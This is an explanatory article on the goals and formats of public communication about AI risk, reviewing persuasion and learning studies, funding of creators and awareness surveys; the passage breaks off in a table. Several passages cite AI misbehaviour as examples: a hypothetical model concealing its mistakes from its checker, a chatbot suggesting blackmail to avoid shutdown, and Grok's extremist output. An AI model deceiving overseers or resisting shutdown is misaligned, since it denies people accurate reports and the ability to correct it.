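# Goals and Formats of AI Safety Public Communication

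## Three aims of communicating AI risk

AI safety communication explains the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to the public, policymakers and people who may work on the problem. It includes YouTube documentaries, TikTok clips, newspaper articles, books, podcasts, campaign emails and talks. Much of it concerns existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The usual argument is that several companies are trying to build systems smarter than people, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure such systems do what their makers want. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research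 Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, goes further and thinks that rushing ahead will very likely cause human extinction. Many specialists reject this view. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species.

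Austin Chen, of the funding platform Manifund, wrote in September 2025 that a video can introduce people to a topic, convince them to take an action such as changing careers or donating, or give information to people working in the field. He was commenting on Abramovitch and Austin's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a study he had co-written and signed with his first name. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, had asked whether a video's value grows with its length, since he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Chen partly agreed. He thought short-form video (clips of up to a few minutes in a scrolling feed) was relatively better at introducing a topic and worse at the other two aims, but he gave no data for this.

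Raising awareness means getting people who have not come across the idea of AI risk to recognise it, and perhaps worry about it. A call to action is a request to do something specific, such as write to a representative, sign a letter, donate or take a course. Information-sharing means giving accurate, usable material to people who already follow or work on AI risk.

| Aim | What changes in the audience | What counts as success | How it typically fails |
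|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Newcomers recognise the idea and may start to worry | They still remember it, roughly right, some time later | They scroll on and forget, or they knew already |
| Call to action | People do the thing requested | Letters, donations or sign-ups that would not have happened otherwise | People agree and do nothing |
| Information-sharing | People already involved understand something new or can do something new | They use the material correctly in their work | The material is wrong, too thin to use, or never reaches them |

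View counts do not show whether any of this has happened. One commenter on Abramovitch and Austin's study compared counting minutes of viewing to counting bednets handed out rather than cases of malaria averted. An awareness video can draw a large audience without introducing anyone to the subject. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker whose channels the study had weighted low, replied to it with *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). His impression from talking to viewers is that people who watch AI safety material on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. If he is right, many of the total views come from the same people.

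People can also recognise a problem without giving it priority. Someone may tell a pollster that AI worries them and still rank it far below paying the rent. An issue's salience is how high people rank it among the problems they care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats raising salience as a main use of media work and cites the 1983 film *The Day After* and the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* among the precedents.

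Calls to action are easier to evaluate because someone can count the letters people send, though some of those people would have written anyway. Information-sharing depends most on fidelity, which is how much of the intended message reaches the audience, including its reasons and caveats. A rough version of the right idea still helps a newcomer, but it may do damage if an adviser puts it in a ministerial briefing.

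Each aim can apply to more than one audience. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* observes that most discussion of the field is about what to say, and instead considers whom to address, naming the public, policymakers and staff at the leading AI laboratories. But the same senator can be a newcomer, the target of a request and a reader of technical briefings within a month. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI planned mostly introductory material for policymakers and their advisers as well as for the public, because some policymakers lack the background to check its claims.

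### Two senses of "informing"

Communicators use the word "inform" both for persuading the public and for supplying information to people already in the field. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, commenting on Abramovitch and Austin's study, wrote that his organisation had spent four years informing the public about existential risk, mostly through newspapers and magazines. It mainly measures what share of readers change their minds about whether AI is such a risk. Noah Wilson likewise defines AI outreach as informing and engaging the general public to grow the movement. Chen's third item was information for people working in the field, who already accept that the subject matters and want material they can use.

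Awareness includes telling the general public something without asking anything of it, while information-sharing equips people already involved. The difference is easy to miss because one budget often pays for both. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds people who make videos or posts for their own audiences, and its stated purpose is "raising awareness and understanding". A listing of the scheme's possible projects includes both daily AI news on TikTok, which fits awareness, and newsletters that explain research papers, which are closer to information-sharing.

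### One finding, told three ways

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests one of its models on office tasks and reports that, in 12 of 200 trials, the model hid its mistakes from the person checking its work. The model did this in none of the trials run after the researchers removed one sentence from its instructions.

A creator who wants awareness might make a 40-second clip. She opens with the cover-up and ends by saying that the company's own researchers had not expected it. She leaves out the 200 trials and the deleted sentence because a viewer who is scrolling will not wait for them. The clip has worked if that viewer remembers a week later that an AI system can conceal things from the people who run it.

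A campaign group with a bill before a committee would describe the finding in one line of its email. The rest would ask supporters to write to their representative before Thursday, and would include a link and a draft letter. The group would judge the email by how many letters supporters sent, and would care little whether they could explain the experiment.

A technical post includes nearly everything that the creator and the campaigners left out. The author quotes the instructions word for word, gives the results before and after the deletion, and considers rival explanations, such as the possibility that the deleted sentence had told the model to appear competent. Readers don't have to do anything afterwards, but the author hopes that another researcher will repeat the test or that a policy adviser will describe it correctly.

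Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, by his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The change clearly helped the video reach more people, but the view count doesn't show what they thought the experiment had found, which a communicator aiming at information-sharing would need to know first.

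### Successive steps or separate jobs

Many practitioners think of the aims as a funnel that leads from first contact to deep involvement, with fewer people at each step. A stranger sees a clip, later watches a long video, then signs a letter or takes a course, and in a few cases ends up working on the problem. MIRI describes a similar path in which people also circle back. Someone hears of AI risk through "wave" content, such as a talk show or social media, looks it up and finds "rock" content, such as a website or book, and then subscribes to a newsletter and sees regular reminders. Mapping the path is meant to show where people drop off.

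Audiences shrink quickly at each step towards action. In the comments under Abramovitch and Austin's study, Trazzi reported that his most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views and brought about 11,000 new followers, which is under 1 per cent, and following an account is a small step. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a similar progression among politicians, from being convinced of the risk to pushing for safety, and then to pushing for it at some personal sacrifice. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who have reached the last stage.

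The evidence that public communication leads people to work on AI safety is mostly their own testimony. Marcus Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All of them named Robert Miles first, and three said they work in the field because of his videos. Their testimony doesn't show how many other viewers never entered the field, or who would have entered it anyway. Abramovitch also thinks a large career change often follows one to three years of contact with the ideas, so a creator who counts clicks in the first week will miss it. Trazzi's account of his own learning fits this. He came across *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could develop, first in a podcast interview, then as a text, then in two different videos, and says each added something.

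On the rival view, introducing, asking and equipping are separate aims, and a communicator should judge each by its own results. One reader commented under Trazzi's post that we do not compare blogs to books. Trazzi's best evidence is a pair of videos made with ControlAI, a British nonprofit that offers a tool for emailing representatives. In May 2025 the small channel Siliconversations released a video devoted entirely to getting viewers to use the tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails.

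He bases that belief on conversations with the two organisations. He gives no count for the larger video, and the channels have different audiences. Still, if he is even roughly right, action does not rise in proportion to attention, and a creator who wants emails has to make the email the focus of the video.

Trazzi takes a middle position. He would keep the funnel as a guide, compare videos only with others of the same kind, and put money where the funnel is narrowest. This seems sensible, though the steps do not always come in order, since a march that calls its participants to action also raises awareness among passers-by. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* agrees that activism will not really work until the public is informed, but credits the protest group PauseAI with helping to inform it.

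### From research to funded creators

For most of its history, MIRI did research and spoke mainly to technical people. It changed course in 2023 and explained why in its January 2024 strategy update. Its leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time. The public had also been more receptive than they expected: an article by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. MIRI would now put policy and communication ahead of research, and use communication to support policy. It aimed for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI and would argue for it bluntly.

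Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought technical arguments for government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI labs were scarcer than public appeals, and that MIRI was better placed to supply them. In the table's terms, she wanted MIRI to put more effort into information-sharing and less into awareness.

The change was slow in practice. The communications team began 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of April. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts in writing for less technical readers than MIRI was used to, and a new website that missed its planned launch dates.

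Donors moved in the same direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some grants had also gone to video. Robert Miles, commenting on Abramovitch and Austin's study, recalled that he first asked for money in about 2018. In 2025 the funding spread to more creators. The Future of Life Institute opened its accelerator that year, had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI paid established YouTubers because they reached far more viewers. Together, all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

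Training programmes for creators came next. In the newsletter version of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco. Mox advertised a paid three-month programme for twenty creators, arguing that a dollar spent on such videos bought about 120 viewer-minutes (one viewer-minute is one person watching one minute of video).

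Chen also founded the Frame Fellowship with Akshyae Singh. Its first cohort ran from January to March 2026. In *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, Singh (2026) reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applications, made over 260 pieces of content that received an estimated 7 million views. These figures come from the organiser and measure output and reach. One lesson he lists is that creators need a clearer idea of how their work is supposed to help, and calls to action that match it.

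Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026 partly funded by MIRI, took nearly 60 creators and required one short video a day from each. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026) reports that the organisers told fellows they did not have to post about AI. The most viewed video on the camp's feed was about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend. One organiser hoped the camp would bring more views per dollar than advertising would buy, and build lasting ties with creators whom the movement could call on later.

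The 14 fellows in Frame's second cohort, which runs in San Francisco from 7 September to 15 November 2026, pursue a mix of these aims. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists a director who will help build a grassroots movement of parents, workers and veterans, a television producer planning a show about AI's hardest questions for a young mainstream audience, and a software engineer who will make long technical explainers on how models work internally.

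## How video, text, audio and live events differ

People who communicate about AI risk can use short clips, long videos, films, articles, books, podcasts, live events and several interactive formats. These formats differ in practice mainly in six ways: who sets the pace, how the audience finds the material, how much argument it can hold, whether people can search and check it, whether the author can correct it later, and whether the audience can respond. The table gives the usual case for each format.

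| Format | Who sets the pace | How the audience arrives | Room for argument | Searching and checking | Later correction | Answering back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clip | Creator, until the viewer scrolls on | Feed | One point | Poor | Delete and repost | Comments |
| Long video | Creator, though viewers can pause or speed up | Feed, search, subscription | One developed argument | Fair, with a transcript and links | Note below the video, or a new upload | Comments |
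| Film | Director | Cinema, streaming menu, invited screening | A story or a set of interviews | Poor | Rare | Only at a screening with a discussion |
| Article | Reader | Search, feed, subscription, shared link | One developed argument with its evidence | Good | Easy online | Comments, letters |
| Book | Reader | Purchase, recommendation | A whole case, with objections | Good, through index and notes | Next edition | Reviews, letters |
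| Podcast | Speakers, though listeners can pause or speed up | Subscription | Hours, loosely ordered | Poor without a transcript | New audio file or later episode | Messages to the host |
| Talk or workshop | Speaker, with stops for questions | Invitation, sign-up | An hour to a day | People can ask the speaker | On the spot, for those present | At once |
| Course | Teacher and learner together | Application, sign-up | Weeks of material | Good, through set readings | Before the next intake | In each session |
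| Quiz | User | Link, feed | One fact per question | Fair, if answers link to sources | Easy | Only by choosing an answer |
| Dashboard | User | Search, link | Many facts, little argument | Good, if entries link to sources | Easy for later visitors | Rarely |
| Chatbot | User | Search, link, existing app | As much as the user asks for | Uneven, since answers vary | New instructions, but old answers stay wrong | At once |

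### Pace and length

Rereading a line of text is easier than finding a passage again in a video. *Comparing Attitudes Toward Different Consent Mediums* reports interviews with people who had received consent information in different media. Most participants thought the video saved time compared with reading, but some thought it was slower than their own reading, or wanted to review a passage and felt that rewinding would waste time. One participant liked being "forced to watch it from beginning to end" because they then took in everything.

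Viewers can play a video faster, but they tend to learn less from it. In *Facilitating or hindering learning*, Huang, Du and Yang (2025) pooled 12 papers on teaching videos and found that faster playback lowered scores by 0.41 standard deviations on tests of remembering and by 0.50 on tests of applying the material. A standard deviation measures how widely scores in a group spread, and by convention a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

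A video's length limits how much argument it can hold. A five-minute video on the immune system by Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, has about 1,186 words of narration, or two pages of text, according to Dikbas Torun's *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* (2026). At that rate, a 40-second clip has room for about 160 words and an hour-long video for about 14,000, a fraction of the length of most books. Pictures add information but rarely convey caveats. The imaginary creator with a 40-second clip about a model that hid its mistakes would have had to cut most of the experiment even if she had wanted to keep it.

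### How the audience gets there

A feed shows people things they did not ask for, which makes it useful for reaching strangers, but a clip there competes from its first second with everything else on the phone. Search brings people who already have a question. Subscribers have liked something earlier, and an invitation lets the organiser choose who attends. MIRI's "wave" content mostly reaches people through feeds, and its "rock" content mostly through search.

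Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, analysed five years of political posts on Facebook and found that videos tended to attract more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But in her controlled experiments, participants showed no consistent preference for video when choosing political material to consume and share. The Facebook result may partly reflect which stories publishers make into videos, or how the platform ranks them.

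### Checking, correcting and answering back

Being able to check a claim matters most when the goal is to share information. Suppose a policy adviser has heard about the model that hid its mistakes but cannot remember whether it did so in 12 of 200 trials or 12 of 20. In the technical post, she can search for the number and read the paragraph around it. If she heard it on a podcast, she needs a transcript or has to listen through the recording to find it. Creators can make a video easier to check by publishing their script and sources below it.

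Mistakes are harder to correct in video than in online text. The author of an online article can change the sentence and add a dated note. A YouTube creator cannot replace footage at the same URL, but can add a note below the video or upload a new version, which starts from zero views while clips of the old one keep circulating. Claims about what AI systems can do may go out of date within months, so they are risky to include in films and printed books, which take a long time to make.

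In a talk or workshop, the speaker finds out immediately what people have misunderstood, and one good question can help everyone present. But these formats are hard to scale because the speaker has to be there each time. A chatbot can answer the individual objections of thousands of people at once, but nobody reviews its answers before users see them. Fidelity varies from one conversation to the next, and a newcomer may not notice a mistake in fluent prose. Quizzes and videos with built-in questions give people less freedom to reply, but they record what people thought the answer was, which a view count doesn't.

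### Why a popular video proves little about video

If a video about AI risk gets a million views and an article gets two thousand, the two usually differ in topic, presenter, length and audience as well as format. Any of these could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that video works better.

ControlAI's paid collaboration far outdrew its own channel because the YouTuber brought an established audience, and views of Drew Spartz's blackmail video rose sharply after its title changed. Since results differ this much among videos alone, a gap between one video and one article is weak evidence of how video and text differ. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of people who read particular articles measure the effect of those articles, so they are also weak evidence about text in general.

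To isolate the effect of the medium, an experimenter has to hold the content constant and randomly assign participants to different versions. This usually means comparing a video with its own transcript. However, a transcript is not what a good writer would have produced from the same material, and participants paid to watch or read do not behave like people scrolling on their phones.

The experiments on persuasion and learning described next cover political adverts, Covid-19, climate fiction, health and university teaching. None concerns AI risk, so anyone applying their findings to AI assumes that audiences respond in a similar way.

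### Experiments on persuasion

The most careful comparison is by Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. The first used 48 professionally made political adverts, and the second used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing.

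The researchers asked participants whether the event in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders "actually said" that public college should be free. They asked separately whether participants agreed with the claim itself.

| Outcome | Video compared with transcript: political adverts | Video compared with transcript: Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | +0.26 | +0.28 |
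| Agreement with the message | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Intention to share it | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Compared with a transcript, video made people noticeably more willing to believe that something had happened but only slightly more willing to agree with the message. Across all 72 clips, video's largest advantage in changing attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. The same pattern held across age, party and political knowledge. Compared with receiving nothing, the transcript raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.14 for the Covid-19 clips, so roughly half of the video's total effect on attitudes came from content that was also in the transcript.

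The experiment with adverts included a question about how important the topic was to participants relative to other issues, which is close to a measure of salience. Compared with receiving nothing, video raised this importance by 0.15 standard deviations and text by 0.11, so the gap between the two media was again small.

For AI risk, the result about belief may be the more useful one. A campaigner who wants people to accept that the head of an AI company admitted the technology could be catastrophic should probably show the footage. But many of the incidents that communicators describe took place inside a computer, where there was nothing to film. An actor reading out a chatbot's blackmail message is a reconstruction, and Wittenberg and colleagues did not test whether viewers believe reconstructions more readily than a written account.

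The main weakness of the design is that participants had to pay attention. Of the 7,982 people who agreed to take part in the first experiment, only 4,629 passed the checks that they could and would watch a video with sound. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may catch people's attention in a feed more than text does, so it could reach a larger audience without being more persuasive to each person. The design could also understate the effect of text, because a well-written article might do better than a transcript. In a follow-up in Wittenberg's dissertation, changes of opinion were still visible several days later after both video and text.

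*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an experiment in the United Kingdom that tested audio separately from video. About 860 people were split into four groups. Three got the same piece of climate fiction as a video, a recording or a text, and the fourth was a control group. Those who watched found it easier to imagine alternatives to the environmental status quo than those who read (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations) or listened (0.24). Viewers also felt happier than readers or listeners. The three versions did not differ significantly in how absorbed people became in the story. Hopeful fiction is quite different from a warning about extinction, so it is hard to say what the same comparison would show for AI.

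There is less evidence about how format affects behaviour. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested an obesity-prevention programme on Dutch adults in both media. Compared with a control group, the video version led to a lower body mass index and lower energy intake, while the text version led only to lower energy intake. Neither made people more active. The researchers conclude that video was more effective at every level of education, but it is weak evidence of a difference between the versions that only one of them beat the control group on body mass index.

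*Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, found inconclusive results for storytelling in short clips. In one influenza study it covers, narrative content did more than plain information to change how threatening people thought the disease was, but had no greater effect on their intentions or behavior. If the same is true of AI risk, stories in short clips would help more with awareness than with calls to action, much as Chen suspected of short-form video in general.

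### Experiments on learning

Video has a clearer advantage over text when the aim is to teach. *Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) combined 105 randomised trials covering 7,776 college students. Behavioral Scientist's *Should Video Lectures Be the New Normal in Higher Ed?* summarises the results. Replacing other teaching with video helped a little on average. The gain was moderate when video replaced a static text and very small when it replaced a teacher. Adding video to existing teaching produced a large gain. Results varied widely between trials, and in some the students with video learned less.

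Interaction also made a difference. Videos did no better than live lessons that were more interactive. In medicine, *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* pooled five studies and found that patients understood more from video than from written information, by 0.65 standard deviations. It found no significant difference between video and talking to the doctor. For an AI safety course, these results favour setting videos as preparation and keeping meetings for discussion.

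Dikbas Torun's experiment measured such a gain in the test scores of 92 first-year students from outside biology. Half watched the Kurzgesagt video, which they could not pause or rewind, and half read a verbatim transcript without pictures. Within each half, some students then went through the material again and others wrote a summary. All took a 25-question test the same day and again a week later.

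| | Watched the video | Read the transcript | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 17.35 | 15.07 | 0.73 |
| One week later | 9.11 | 7.33 | 0.85 |

Each question had five options, so a student who guessed every answer would average 5. After a week, the video group was still ahead, but both groups' scores had fallen by about half. A communicator who measures understanding just after the video ends will overestimate how much viewers retain.

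This study has limitations. Everyone in a given laboratory session received the same version, so students were not randomized individually and the groups may have differed from the start. The study also compared an expensive animation with unillustrated text. Dikbas Torun notes that illustrations might have narrowed the gap, and cites a recent experiment with the opposite result, in which students who read and reread a text on screen did better than those who watched and rewatched a video with the same content.

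Her prediction rests on the theory that people process words and pictures in separate channels, each with limited capacity, and learn more when they connect the two. A narrated animation uses both channels, which should help most with a process that moves and that nobody can see directly, such as immune cells attacking bacteria. Parts of AI safety involve similar processes. For example, an animation can show how training adjusts a model's internal settings step by step. Animation would probably add less to the argument that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and plain text may explain it just as well.

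Recorded narration is a cheap way to add sound to an article, but it seems to do little for people who are already reading. In a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,945 participants, Clinton-Lisell found only a trivial overall benefit from listening while reading. Narration may still be worth having for people who would otherwise not read the piece.

### Tests of AI-risk cards and dashboards

Two studies by researchers mostly at Nokia Bell Labs test material about AI risk on people outside the field. Both deal with everyday systems such as facial recognition, and neither covers existential risk.

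*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a card meant as a readable substitute for the long reports that companies write about the effects of their AI systems. Twelve people in three focus groups sketched what the card should contain. Its single page gives the system's purpose, legal risk level and benefits, the data it uses, a way to complain, and a grid showing each risk, the measures against it and the people it affects. An early version scored at a reading level suitable for 16- to 17-year-olds.

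The researchers then recruited 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails, each supporting or opposing a different supermarket system, using the card for one and a full report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

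| Group | Email grade with report | Email grade with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Seventy per cent of the public preferred the card, compared with 58 per cent of each expert group. Some participants thought it had too little detail, and one developer said it was so simple that something might be missing from the big picture.

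The card and the report were both written documents, so the whole difference came from length and layout. Such a large effect without a change of medium suggests that a communicator with a dull report might do better to redesign it than to turn it into a video. The grading somewhat favours the card, because graders gave top marks to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and countermeasures, and the card has a labelled section for each. A good grade also doesn't show that the writer's view was sound, or that anyone would have written the email unprompted.

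The other study, *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024), describes an interactive website about uses of facial recognition. The researchers first showed 40 people three designs: a dashboard to explore, a narrative infographic, and a simulation with menus. Twenty-two preferred the infographic. The finished Atlas therefore starts with a guided sequence that sorts 138 dots, one for each use, by level of risk before letting visitors explore on their own. A language model generated the uses and their risks and benefits. Human raters judged 93 per cent of the risks and 82 per cent of the benefits correct, although they often disagreed with one another.

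The test randomly assigned 140 people, matched to the US population, to use either the Atlas or an ordinary dashboard, with 70 in each group. They then wrote to policymakers about which uses to stop or approve. Fifty-three per cent of the Atlas group said their tool had helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32 per cent of the dashboard group. The Atlas scored 68 out of 100 for usability, and the dashboard scored 50.

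These are users' opinions of the tool, and nobody tested what they had learned. People spent longer on the Atlas, which the researchers take as a sign of interest, but the guided tour may account for some of the extra time. Each group used an interactive website, so the study cannot show whether either site would have worked better than a good article. In their comments, 20 participants indicated that the Atlas was little help to people who already held strong opinions about facial recognition.

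## Making people aware of AI risk

Campaigners tend to use "awareness" for four separate outcomes: hearing that AI might cause human extinction, judging it likely, worrying about it, and ranking it high among public problems (salience). A person can have heard of the risk but think it unlikely, or think it likely but rarely worry about it, so pollsters need a different question for each outcome.

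In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22 per cent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In their daily lives, fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot about AI, and 72 per cent worried little or not at all. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from five options, 4 per cent picked AI and 42 per cent picked nuclear war. Wilson cites these figures in *Effective AI Outreach* and argues that at least 22 per cent of people should worry a lot. But people believe in many dangers without worrying much about them, especially distant dangers they feel unable to affect.

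Answers about likelihood also depend heavily on the wording. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, but half gave about 15 per cent or more. Rethink Priorities (2024) compares this with a YouGov question that let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In 2023, about 17 per cent chose AI and 55 per cent chose nuclear war. Yet 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* discusses a poll in which 46 per cent were concerned about AI causing extinction. Campaigners can quote the 17 per cent to show that the public needs educating, or the 46 per cent to show that it already agrees.

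One clip is enough to introduce someone to the idea of AI risk. It probably takes an argument or a source they trust to change how likely they think the risk is. Raising AI's rank among people's fears is harder still, because AI competes with everything else in the news. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in April 2026, fear of the country entering another world war rose from sixth place to second. One of the survey's leaders linked this to the conflict with Iran, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. AI could have fallen in the ranking that month even if a campaign had made millions of people more worried about it.

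Worrying about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that people who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed alert to the harm it does now.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested articles and videos about AI and extinction on 850 people in two studies. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, who posts under his first name, describes its ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each group saw a different item. Three were videos, including one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and seven were articles, three of them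 from Dutch newspapers.

Before and after seeing an item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause it. Georgiadis counted someone's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Between 26 and 64 per cent of participants did so, depending on the item, and the average was 40 per cent. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

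This pre/post survey asked the same questions before and after exposure, and it had no control group. Some people in a control group, reading an unrelated article instead, would have changed their lists anyway after a few more minutes' thought. Georgiadis's scoring counted every rise as a success and every fall as no effect, so random changes of mind could only push the result up. A reader, Vasco Grilo, objected to this scoring, and Barten replied that the full paper also gives average changes.

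The second set of questions also came straight after the material. Someone who had just read that AI could end humanity could list it as a threat without having changed their mind. The material probably had some effect, since only about 7 per cent of participants had listed AI beforehand, but 40 per cent is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

The comparisons between items are weak too. Videos raised awareness by 4.8 percentage points more than articles, but all three videos were in English and three of the articles were Dutch, so differences between the countries may account for part of the gap. The CNN segment did especially well. One commenter credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the segment was an interview with the author James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. Fifty people per item is too small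 a sample to tell whether Hawking's reputation made the difference.

The second study, in April 2023, showed seven items to 350 Americans and added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. The figures below come from *AI X-risk in the News*.

| Item | Share whose awareness rose | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction by AI | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
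| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Larger increases in estimated likelihood did not consistently come with larger increases in concern. The Fox News video raised the estimate about as much as The Economist did, but raised concern less than half as much. Barten and Yampolskiy's article had one of the smallest effects on the estimate, but raised concern as much as Yudkowsky's, which changed the estimate most. Groups this small can differ by chance. A few people can also shift an average substantially. The median estimate for the Fox News video changed much less than the average, so this probably happened there.

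More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 to 62 per cent for Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more people. That is plausible, but the outlets also ran different stories featuring different people.

In 2025 Barten wrote that the Observatory's average persistent conversion rate was 22 per cent, meaning the share of people who came to see AI as an existential risk and still did so later. Neither of the first two studies followed participants up, and the first relied on earlier research for the idea that about half of such effects last. In a funding appeal, Barten put the immediate rate for the Observatory's own articles at 34 to 50 per cent, "of which about half remains over time". Halving those rates gives roughly 22 per cent, so that figure still lacks a control group and also depends on an assumption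 about how much of the effect lasts.

Barten estimates from this rate that the Observatory's media work has converted about 1.8 million people, which implies about 8 million readers. He concedes that his audience figures are based mainly on circulation and may be too high. A larger problem is that the rate comes from Prolific participants who were paid to read the article, which newspaper subscribers can skip.

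### Noah Wilson's three-minute texts

Wilson ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family and 80 from Prolific. He randomly assigned each person to read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried, and another explained how AI systems can follow goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The last told a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

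Participants then said whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine per cent were more concerned: 27 per cent slightly, 31 per cent moderately and 21 per cent much more. Nineteen per cent reported no change and 2 per cent were less concerned. Eighty per cent became more supportive of federal regulation. The exercise took an average of three minutes and one second, including the questions and the payment details.

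Wilson concludes that opinion about AI risk is "highly tractable", or easy to change, but his study design can't support this. He randomly assigned participants to texts, so he could compare the texts with one another, but nobody read an unrelated text, and he didn't measure opinions beforehand. Participants had to judge how their own opinions had changed, and most could guess which answer he hoped for. Three of the five options meant "more concerned" and only one meant "less". Some people would probably have ticked "slightly more concerned" even after reading an unrelated text.

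The comparison Wilson did randomise was inconclusive. On a scale from −1 to 3, the story raised concern by 1.88 and the text about literal goals by 1.24, but differences this large would arise about 18 per cent of the time if all four texts worked equally well. He also cites Cohen's f as evidence of a moderate shift in concern, but in this design it measures how much the four texts' effects differed. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

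The pilot suggests that these texts did not put most people off, which is useful to know before spending money on them. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents from Prolific, so a control group of 20 would have cost about $31.

### AI in Context

In 2025 the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours started AI in Context, a YouTube channel with long, cinematic videos about AI risk. The first dramatised the *AI 2027* scenario, and the team had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second, known as MechaHitler, covered the extremist output of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

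| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
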